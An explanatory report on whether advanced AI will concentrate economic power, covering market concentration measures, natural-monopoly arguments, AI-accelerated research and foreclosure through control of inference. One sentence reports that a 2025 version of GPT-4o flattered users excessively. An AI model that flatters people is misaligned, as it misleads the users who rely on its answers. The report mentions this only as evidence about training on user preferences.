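# How the public and experts judge the risk that AI will concentrate economic power in a few companies

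## The prediction and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming and analysing data. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, and some also own the data centres that run these systems. Economists, competition authorities and AI researchers disagree about how much power this will give those companies, and over what.

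One prediction is that within a decade or two, advanced AI will make a few companies so valuable that they have extreme influence over markets, the economy or government. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, presented roughly this statement to US voters and AI researchers in October 2023, as one of 18 possible harms. By "advanced AI" they meant technology much more capable than the systems of the day, able to outperform people at a growing number of tasks. What counts as advanced therefore depends on the date, and some of what respondents had to imagine in 2023 is on sale at the end of 2026.

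### Three claims in one

The prediction sounds like a single event, but it contains three claims:

1. A few firms dominate the supply of AI.
2. Those firms dominate the wider economy.
3. They gain extreme influence over government.

Each can be true without the next. A few firms could sell nearly all AI without dominating the economy. Electricity offers a precedent. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out that the greatest benefits of electrification arose across the industries that used electric power, not only in the one that sold it. Zeytoon-Nejad still expects that AI may produce dominant firms with both economic and political influence. If AI follows the path of electricity, most of the new wealth will go to the hospitals, factories and software firms that buy it. Cheap AI might also open up other markets. Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition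 effects of AI adoption in downstream markets* describes work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly wealthy governments, on how AI may make it easier for new firms to enter the markets where businesses use it.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect, though, because an AI company can sell a model to law firms and also sell legal advice, while a power company does not normally compete with the factories it supplies. How well the precedent applies depends on whether AI companies remain only suppliers and on how much they can charge.

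Economic dominance can also stop short of political control. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a court found that Microsoft held a monopoly over operating systems for IBM-compatible personal computers and had used it to keep out rival browsers. Microsoft settled and agreed to end some of that conduct. The government thus constrained a dominant technology firm, but this is only modest reassurance because Microsoft dominated one product and not a whole economy.

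A firm may not need to dominate the wider economy to gain political influence, because a strong position in AI alone could be enough. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that dominant firms active at several stages of the AI industry could shape regulation through lobbying and undue influence.

The probability a person gives the prediction depends on how they interpret it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two people both give an 80% chance to a few firms dominating AI, a 50% chance to those firms dominating the economy if that happens, and a 50% chance to their gaining extreme influence over government if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Although they agree on these estimates, one person will answer 80% if they think the prediction is only about the AI market, and the other will answer 20% if they think it covers the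 whole sequence.

### Monopoly, oligopoly and market power

A monopoly is a market with one seller, and an oligopoly is a market with a few. In a natural monopoly, a single firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could, so the market tends towards one seller. Market concentration is how much of a market's sales a few firms hold.

Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing its customers to rivals. Nearly every business has a little. *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 Department of Justice report that the department withdrew a year later but that is still a useful summary of the case law, gives the example of a dry cleaner whose customers will pay slightly more to avoid walking an extra block or two. No one thinks this calls for regulation, and courts look instead for monopoly power, which the Supreme Court has defined as the power to control prices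 or exclude competition.

Under US law, a "monopolist" need not be the only seller. The FTC uses the word for a firm with significant and durable market power, and says courts typically do not find such power in a firm with less than half the sales in its market. Judge Learned Hand's rule of thumb, from the case against the Aluminum Company of America, was that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is certainly not enough. It is also legal to win a monopoly by offering a better product, so the prediction could come true without any company breaking the law.

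"Durable" is the difficult word to apply to AI. When technology changes rapidly, a firm with a large share of sales today may lose them to a better product next year. The Department of Justice report quotes a description of the extreme case as "a series of temporary monopolies". Each firm looks dominant when its market share is measured but cannot raise prices for long.

The prediction describes a wider outcome, power concentration, in which a few firms shape markets, the whole economy or government decisions. No court has a test for it. Market concentration and market power are evidence about whether a few firms shape markets, but only indirect evidence about whether they shape the whole economy or government decisions.

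### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To compute it, take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the largest firm here adds sixteen times as many points as the smallest with only four times the sales. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a market with one seller.

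US competition agencies use the index to screen mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Its explainer, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. A market with five equal firms scores 2,000 and is therefore highly concentrated, while one with six scores 1,667 and is moderately concentrated.

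If a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, the agencies presume that the deal harms competition, and the companies have to rebut that presumption. The increase equals twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger of the two smallest firms in the example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points and take the market to 3,400. In *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, Brown (2026) reported in January that the FTC was applying these guidelines to mergers involving AI. The cut-offs are a policy judgement. The agencies raised them in 2010 and went back to the older, stricter ones in 2023.

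The index depends on how the market is defined. In a well-known case, the chemical company du Pont made more than 70% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane accounted for less than 20% of sales of flexible packaging. Du Pont's cellophane alone adds at least 4,900 points to the index if the market is cellophane, but fewer than 400 if it is flexible packaging. Anyone measuring concentration in AI has to make a similar choice between "AI models", "AI models for programming" and "software". The index also doesn't reflect a market's size, so a village with only one bakery scores 10,000 for bakeries. A high score in AI would support the claim about the supply of AI, but would not be evidence for or against the claims about the economy and government.

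### The layers of the AI industry

The AI market is several markets layered on one another. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, count five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. Training data is mainly used to build the models, so the other four layers are enough for most purposes.

The bottom layer consists of specialised chips that carry out the enormous number of calculations AI needs. Nvidia leads, with AMD and Intel as competitors, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's 2023 share of the market for graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, at over 90%. That share alone would put the index above 8,100. Its share may be lower now, but the market would still count as highly concentrated even if Nvidia lost half of that 2023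 share.

Cloud computing companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out access to them. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives worldwide market shares for the third quarter of 2026 from the analysts Synergy Research Group: Amazon Web Services 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist AI cloud company CoreWeave 2% each. The squares of all the listed shares add up to roughly 1,350, which is moderate concentration.

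The OECD brief cites an older and higher figure for the three largest cloud providers, a combined share of 74% in 2023. That share implies an index of at least 1,825, just over the threshold for high concentration. Synergy puts the same three firms at 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. The gap between the two sources may come as much from what each one counts as from any real decline in the firms' share. Cloud computing is close enough to the threshold that whether it qualifies as "highly concentrated" depends on which data are used.

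The next layer is foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains once at high cost and then adapts to many uses. The companies that build the most capable ones are called frontier developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead at the end of 2026. Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, also build large models. So do Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release open-weight models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The OECD calls this layer highly oligopolistic because entry costs so much, but it also finds that a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months. This is the industry's clearest case of high concentration without an obviously durable leader. According to the brief, concentration is a reason to look into how firms behave, but it does not by itself establish that competition has failed.

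The top layer consists of applications, the products people use. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's programming assistant GitHub Copilot are among the best known, and many smaller firms build products on models they rent from others. The layer as a whole is crowded, but a single product can still dominate its niche. ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, and that share alone adds 3,600 points to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

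Several companies appear in more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains frontier models and sells applications. Microsoft and Amazon are active in most of the same layers, and Anthropic, a model developer, now appears in the cloud rankings. An index calculated separately for each layer does not capture this overlap, and a company with a moderate share of every layer may be harder to dislodge than one with a large share of a single layer.

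### Likelihood and impact

A likelihood rating is a person's judgement of how probable an outcome is, and an impact rating is their judgement of how much it would affect society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for these on separate sliders, with likelihood running from 0 to 100% and impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

A single question about how worried people are would not separate likelihood from impact. One person may think that AI monopolies are almost certain but not very harmful, much as many people live comfortably with one dominant search engine. Another may think them unlikely but ruinous for democracy. Both might call themselves "somewhat concerned", but they would want quite different things from a government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that researchers need to examine the causes of an outcome when two groups disagree about its likelihood, and its consequences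 when they disagree about its impact. Prevention makes most sense for harms that people rate as likely.

Multiplying the two ratings may not give a valid measure of expected harm, because the impact scale is labelled with words instead of units, and "catastrophic" may not be any fixed number of times worse than "minor". For example, a likelihood of 80% with an impact of 20 out of 100 gives 16, as does a likelihood of 20% with an impact of 80, but the expected harm may not be the same.

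Multiplying likelihood by impact is even riskier because the prediction contains three claims. A respondent may think of the AI market when judging likelihood and the capture of government when judging impact. The product of those two ratings would not measure the risk of either outcome.

### A horizon of ten to twenty years

"The next decade or two" ends between late 2033 and late 2043 for people who answered in October 2023, and between 2036 and 2046 for anyone who considers the same words at the end of 2026. The phrase also doesn't specify how long the dominance has to last. A firm that dominates the economy in 2031 and collapses in 2034 would fit a literal reading, but probably not what most people have in mind.

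AI has surprised experts over far shorter periods. In a note added to the *International AI Safety Report* just before publication, Bengio (2025) described one such surprise. The report's 96 experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced a model that made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. If experts can misjudge AI's progress over a few months, their forecasts of who will profit from it in 2040 should be treated as very uncertain.

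Extrapolating from current growth does not produce a reliable forecast. Haranas reports that cloud spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, having doubled in eight quarters. At that pace, it would reach about $21 trillion a year in ten years, well over half of what the US economy produces now, and nearly $700 trillion in twenty, several times the world's present output. The growth has to slow at some point, and how large these companies become depends heavily on whether it slows in 2028 or in 2038.

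Besides the technology, a forecast about power concentration has to account for court rulings, elections, wars and the decisions of a few executives, none of which follows a steady trend. Feedback is also much slower than in weather forecasting, where forecasters learn from their mistakes by the next morning. Nobody can confirm a 2023 forecast of "no" until 2033 at the earliest.

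## Why a few firms may come to supply the most capable AI

The main economic reason to expect concentration in AI is its cost structure. A frontier model is very expensive to train but cheap to run, so a company with many customers has a lower training cost per customer than a company with few. Railways and electricity grids have a similar cost structure, and those industries usually ended up with one supplier or a handful.

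### Fixed cost, marginal cost and natural monopoly

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. A marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI model, the fixed cost is mostly training, and the marginal cost is mostly the computing and electricity needed to answer one more request. With fixed cost F, marginal cost c and Q units sold, the total cost is

C(Q) = F + cQ

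and the average cost of a unit is

C(Q)/Q = F/Q + c

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train, each unit of service costs $1 to supply, and customers want 10 billion units. A single firm serving everyone spends $20 billion, or $2 a unit. If two firms each train a model and split the customers equally, each spends $15 billion to supply 5 billion units, or $3 a unit. The industry then spends an extra $10 billion on a second model to supply the same amount of service.

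Economists call a cost function like this subadditive: C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) whenever Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. Subadditivity is the formal definition of a natural monopoly. The formula above always meets it, because two firms pay F twice. How much that matters depends on the size of the market:

| Units sold | Average cost, one firm | Average cost, two equal firms | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
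| 1 billion | $11.00 | $21.00 | 91% |
| 10 billion | $2.00 | $3.00 | 50% |
| 100 billion | $1.10 | $1.20 | 9% |
| 1 trillion | $1.01 | $1.02 | 1% |

In a large enough market, a second firm adds almost nothing to the average cost. Growing demand for AI therefore weakens the argument that AI is a natural monopoly, unless training costs grow as fast.

The cost structure also favors the firm that already sells more. If one of the two firms in the 10-billion-unit market has three quarters of the sales, its average cost is $2.33 per unit and its rival's is $5. The larger firm can profitably charge $2.50, but at that price the smaller one loses $2.50 on every unit. If the two models are identical, a price war can ruin both firms, because each gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to $1, where neither recovers its training cost. A newcomer that foresees this may decide not to train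 a model.

The formula assumes the marginal cost stays at $1 at any scale, which may not be true. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the first factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. An AI company with no spare chips is in a similar position.

### How the argument has changed since 2023

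Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied this reasoning to AI when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the clear leader. They examined economies of scale, the range of uses for one model, network effects, the advantages of moving first, and shortages of data, computing power and skilled staff. They concluded that these forces together push the market for the most capable models strongly towards natural monopoly, and that it might end up with one or a few leading producers. They expected intense competition in the market for less capable models.

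A year later, in November 2024, 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. The leaderboard ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and OpenAI's best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, a situation close to the price war in the example above.

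Korinek and Vipra therefore described the market as fiercely competitive, but they thought it might concentrate later. Their precedent was the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets also began with rapid entry and years of losses, until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survivors started to earn monopoly profits. On this view, AI companies are accepting low prices now for a chance to dominate the market later. But prices would also be low in a market that stayed competitive, so low prices alone don't show whether the AI market will concentrate.

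Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a study for the research organisation RAND, broke the question into five criteria:

- **Homogeneity:** customers regard the rival products as interchangeable.
- **Economies of scale:** the average cost falls as a firm sells more.
- **Sunk cost:** a firm cannot get its investment back if it leaves the market.
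- **Network effects:** the product becomes more valuable as more people use it.
- **Economies of scope:** one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could.

They described how developers build foundation models, adapted the criteria to that process and applied them to the market at the time. They counted training data, research and the computing used for training as fixed costs, and the computing needed to run a model as a less significant variable cost.

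On the evidence available in 2026, the market meets some of these criteria better than others. It clearly has economies of scale. Much of the investment is also sunk, since a developer that gives up can sell its chips but will get little for a model that rivals have overtaken. The evidence for homogeneity and network effects is much weaker. The biggest dispute is over how large the fixed cost is compared with the size of the market.

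### The size of the training bill

OpenAI reported that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cost closer to $1 billion. A tenfold rise in under two and a half years would be roughly in line with the longer trend. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years.

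Goldstein and Salib argue that even $1 billion is small next to the market. They cite an expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025, and put the cost of running ChatGPT for its users at perhaps $5 billion. Training would then make up a sixth of the combined cost of training and running the model. Paying for training twice would raise the industry's total cost by about 17%, compared with 50% in the example above, so such a market has room for several firms.

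Goldstein and Salib's figure for training leaves a lot out. Korinek and Vipra point out that published estimates usually cover only the final training run and omit the trial runs before it. Salaries and other research add further costs. Goldstein and Salib themselves think that investment in research, development and growth is probably the main reason frontier developers lose money. If the full fixed cost of staying at the frontier were $10 billion (an invented figure) instead of $1 billion, a second supplier would raise the total cost by two thirds. The full cost is the better measure here, because a company that stopped doing research would soon fall behind. Using it instead of the cost of the final training run makes the case for natural monopoly considerably stronger.

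### A lead that has to be bought again

An AI developer has to pay for a new model every time the best models improve, whereas a railway company could use a line for decades after laying it. The OECD brief found that a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months, so rivals get a new chance with each generation. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though Google had more money and computing power than any start-up and had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

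Short product lives also make the cost problem worse. Suppose the $10 billion model in the example would sell its 10 billion units over a year. If a better model replaces it after four months, it sells only a third as many, and its average cost rises from $2 to $4. Frequent replacement thus makes it easier to overtake the leader but harder for many firms to keep competing.

How many firms can stay in the market depends on whether training costs or revenues grow faster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one generation of models brings in a total of $60 billion more than it costs to run, and that each firm must spend $10 billion to take part. Six firms can break even. If the next generation doubles the surplus to $120 billion but triples the entry cost to $30 billion, only four can. After one more such step, only two can. If the surplus also triples each time, six firms can still break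 even. The real number would be lower in each case, since competition reduces the surplus. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether costs or revenues would grow faster, and it remains unclear.

A company can compete for less money by staying slightly behind the most capable models. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million for a model much more capable than the original GPT-4. That figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others could build on that research once DeepSeek had published it.

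They add a second reason, which comes from the scaling laws that relate a model's errors to the computing used to train it. In their simplest form,

L = aC^(−α)

where L is the model's average prediction error, C is the amount of computing, and a and α are constants. If α is 0.05, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing has an error only 12% higher. Each further improvement costs the leader much more than the last one did, while the follower gets most of the way for a fraction of the price.

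A firm close behind the leaders may be good enough for customers who need letters drafted or documents summarised, but it is less useful to those who pay for the hardest work, such as finding flaws in critical software before an attacker does. The market could plausibly end up with a few firms at the frontier and many just behind it. The prediction about "the supply of AI" would then be true only of the most capable models.

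A leading developer may also be unable to afford its next model. If training costs kept tripling from $1 billion in 2025, a single model would cost $1 trillion by about 2031. Few if any companies could pay that alone, and as Korinek and Vipra observe, no sector can grow faster than the whole economy forever. If spending levels off, followers have time to catch up. Developers might instead pool their money or rely on the same investors, which could reduce the number of independent frontier developers even if none had outperformed the others. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion in a single round from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

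### One model, many uses

A model that can check computer code can also copyedit an article, plan a holiday or give health advice. Suppose a foundation model costs $10 billion to train and another $0.5 billion to adapt to each use. One company could serve four uses for $12 billion, while four companies that each trained their own model for one use would spend $42 billion in total. Such savings are called economies of scope. Vipra and Korinek found only "some" in 2023, but in their later paper they expected them to be very large.

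This is a good argument for expecting few foundation models, but a much weaker one for expecting few companies to sell AI products. A company that specializes in medical software, for example, doesn't have to train a foundation model. It can rent one or download an open-weight model and pay only for the adaptation. Many businesses also have records that the model developer lacks. A manufacturer's data on its own machines may be more useful for adapting a model to its factory than anything on the public internet.

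### Scarce people and leaking know-how

Relatively few people know how to build frontier models, and training more people takes years. Korinek and Vipra explain that these people tend to gather in the same places because researchers want to work with good colleagues and enough computing power to test their ideas. A newcomer often has to hire staff away from the leaders and pay them extra to move. Universities, which normally train the next generation, are losing researchers too. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

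AI talent is so scarce that hiring it can require pay most start-ups cannot afford. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a report that Meta hired one Apple executive with a package worth more than $200 million.

However, the same movement of staff also spreads knowledge. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. New methods have also spread quickly. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's and Google's best models were reasoning models too.

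Most AI labs shared their findings on model design fairly freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Korinek and Vipra report that competition has since ended that practice. Know-how probably still spreads between labs, but more slowly and at greater expense, which favours companies that can afford to hire the people who have it.

### Learning from users

Having more users can help a company improve its AI model. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, described in January 2025 how people's interactions with a model generate data that its developer can use to retrain it. If the improved model then attracts more users, a small initial lead could become very hard to close. Zeytoon-Nejad likewise counts learning from use among the reasons successful AI firms may pull further ahead.

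The strength of the loop depends on how much the developer learns from each additional user. Suppose quality rises by one point every time the number of users grows tenfold. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. A rival with 90 million would be one point behind, and a rival with 9 million would be only two points behind, despite having a hundredth of ChatGPT's users. Korinek and Vipra cite a theoretical result by the economist Joshua Gans that lagging firms can even benefit from this kind of learning if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

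Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This requires good problems and virtual environments to practise in, which are scarce. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib see a sign of this in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to deal with in April 2025 because it flattered people excessively.

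Goldstein and Salib may be dismissing user data too quickly. A company whose AI does paid work in thousands of offices can see where it fails and use that to decide what to train the next model on. They accept that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. Still, AI lacks the direct network effect that protects a social network like Facebook, which people join because their friends are there. A ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour signs up.

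AI products also differ, which makes it harder for one firm to take the whole market. A programmer may prefer Claude for coding and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may pay for both. Such differences would let several developers charge more than their marginal cost. If the differences fade, a price war becomes more likely. *Up the Stack*, an analysis of how AI companies could become profitable, predicts that competition will eventually push the price of using a model close to the cost of running it. Developers would then have to earn their profits from other sources, such as products built into customers' businesses.

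### AI that speeds up AI research

Another argument is specific to AI, while all those so far would apply, to some degree, to other software. A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, so the company with the best model may also make the fastest progress. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and say it could let the leader keep extending its lead, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner ends up with a large monopoly.

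When AI progress speeds up, the leading firm's advantage in capability can grow even if its follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the follower stays six months behind on the same path. If capability doubles every year, the leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the ratio is 8, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 64. The delay grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as more computing power bought with the profits from being first. Leaked know-how, by contrast, shortens the delay.

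A six-month lead might matter little in the first case and a great deal in the last. A company with a model 64 times as capable as anyone else's could win many contracts, patents and customers before its rivals caught up. Faster progress could therefore make a short lead much more valuable.

The best public evidence on the pace is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

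Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, the loss falls more in the nine months after the change than in the four years before it.

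This striking change may have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep fall could therefore reflect a backlog of human work that was released all at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know it is true. It fits the timing well. If it is right, the improvement should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but less than a year of data is too little to show whether that is happening.

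In another LessWrong comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's models. dprkay guessed that capabilities jumped once when the larger Mythos models arrived and then improved about 1.6 times as fast as before, perhaps because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos. Rivals can match a one-off jump by training a larger model of their own. The feedback argument depends on a lasting increase in speed, and an informal reading of one chart is only weak evidence for that.

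A model's quality also depends on more than pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore lead in pretraining and still have the weaker product. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI didn't gain a lasting monopoly from this, because its rivals soon built reasoning models too.

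OpenAI's record also cannot show whether its lead over other companies is growing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve, which has also been falling. So far, there is good evidence that frontier developers are improving their models quickly, but little evidence that one of them is gaining a permanent lead. This could change soon. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

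Access to the best models would then matter a lot. Rivals can pay to use the models a company sells, but not those it keeps for its own researchers. OpenAI's record already includes an internal model. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools, but warn that this could conflict with safety.

Safety rules could also shorten a lead. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The first developer to reach a limit would have to wait while its rivals got closer. But as Lorica notes, Anthropic has warned that a developer could spend the wait on reinforcement learning or on finding better training methods. Its lead might then keep growing in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

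## Control of chips, cloud computing and access to customers

A company can become powerful in AI without having the best model. Even a developer with an excellent model needs chips to run it and a way to reach customers, and a company that controls either can take much of the developer's profit or favour a competing product.

Foreclosure means using control of an input or a sales channel to shut rivals out of another market. For example, a cloud company could refuse to rent chips to a competing AI developer, or a phone maker could allow only its own AI assistant on its phones.

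### Raising a rival's costs

A firm can also shut out a rival without refusing to deal with it. For example, a developer might sell access to its model and also sell its own legal assistant for $35 a month (all figures here are invented). A start-up uses the same model to sell a similar assistant at the same price. For each customer, the start-up pays the developer $20 for access and spends $10 on everything else, which leaves a profit of $5. The developer also spends $10 on everything else for each customer of its own assistant, and running the model costs it $8 per customer, whichever assistant the customer uses. It therefore earns $12 from each of the start-up's customers and $17 from each of its own.

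If the developer raises the access price to $26, the start-up's costs rise to $36 and it loses money on every customer. If the start-up then closes, its 1,000 customers have to find another assistant, and the developer loses $12,000 a month in profit from access. If 800 of those customers move to the developer's own assistant, it earns $13,600 from them, which is more than it lost. If only 600 do, because the rest prefer an assistant built on another company's model, it earns $10,200, which is less than it lost. The developer could also leave the price alone and slow down the start-up's service. If the start-up had to spend $6 more per customer to make up for that, the effect would be the same, but the slowdown would be much harder to prove.

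In the same example, if the access price is $25, the start-up makes no profit and the developer earns $17 from every customer, whichever assistant they use. The developer then gains nothing by driving the start-up out. A developer has more to gain from foreclosure when competition between developers keeps the access price low, but that competition also gives the start-up other models to switch to. The risk is probably greatest when a start-up chose its model in a competitive market and switching has since become expensive.

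### A formal model of the "inference bottleneck"

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, working paper, April 2026) presents a formal model of this trade-off. In the model, one company provides inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, and also sells its own application. Several identical rivals build applications on the company's service, and consumers choose among all the applications.

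The provider moves first. It sets the price of access, the quality of service its own application gets and the quality its rivals get. Quality here includes speed, reliability, the length of text the model can handle and access to features. The rivals then decide whether to enter. Finally, all the firms decide how much to invest in their applications and set their prices, and consumers choose. The gap between the quality the provider gives itself and the quality it gives its rivals is

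gap = [α·m·s₀·(1 − s₀ + s) − p·ρ·η/q] / γ

The first term in the brackets is what the provider gains by taking customers from rivals. It depends on how much inference affects an application's quality (α), the profit margin (m) and market share (s₀) of the provider's own application, and the market share of each rival (s). The second term is the access revenue the provider loses when worse service drives rivals away. It depends on the access price (p), the probability that a rival enters (ρ), how strongly entry responds to quality (η) and the quality rivals get (q). The last symbol, γ, is the cost of providing better service.

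A provider gains from disadvantaging rivals when the extra profit from its own application exceeds the revenue it loses from selling them access. It is therefore most tempted when its application is very profitable, the price of access is low and rivals have no other supplier. Poor service also harms rivals indirectly, because a rival that expects fewer customers has less reason to improve its product.

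Besanson adds three variations:

- A provider can offer good service until rivals have built their products around it, and then let the service get worse.
- An AI assistant that chooses tools for its users can favour its owner's tools.
- A developer can keep its best model from most customers, which gives it an advantage that ordinary competition doesn't erode.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at cybersecurity. The partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic promised a wider release once it had safeguards. Those facts fit a safety motive better than an attempt to shut out competitors, but the case shows why outsiders might want to check a company's reasons for restricting access.

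The paper is a good guide to when a provider would want to disadvantage its rivals, but its ratings of actual companies are not evidence that any provider does so. On a scale from 0 to 1, it puts the gap at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. The paper's own formula and inputs do not produce the Google figure. With α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals, the first term is at most 0.084 however the firms divide the market. The second term is at least 0.0375 and γ is 1, so the gap must be below 0.05. Besanson describes the ratings as illustrative and notes that nobody had systematically measured such gaps.

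The proposed remedy, "Neutral Inference", extends an earlier proposal by Besanson and Celani. It would apply to providers whose customers depend on them, compete with them and cannot easily switch, once there was evidence of discrimination. It has four parts:

- **Equal service:** rivals get about the same quality as the provider's own applications.
- **Open routing:** an assistant keeps records that auditors can check of which tools it considered and which it chose.
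- **Fair terms:** similar customers get similar terms, and the provider doesn't punish those who also use its competitors.
- **Justified restrictions:** a developer that withholds a model publishes its reasons, doesn't exclude competitors for commercial reasons and sets conditions for a wider release.

An auditor could test for equal service by sending identical requests through the provider's own application and through paid access on the same day. The comparison would be imperfect because such applications usually include extra software. The proposal allows small differences in quality because strict equality might discourage companies from investing in computing capacity.

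### How concentrated each layer is

*Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) has the newest figures for chips. *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) and *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (Evertiq, 2026) give estimates for chip manufacturing from the research firm TrendForce. Haranas covers cloud computing, and Epoch AI has estimated who owns the world's AI chips.

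| Market | Date | Largest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by chip supplier | November 2026 (published) | Nvidia about 60% | Hindustan Times |
| Contract chip manufacture | Second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Focus Taiwan, Evertiq |
| Cloud computing | Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Haranas |
| AI computing power, by owner | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% together | Epoch AI |

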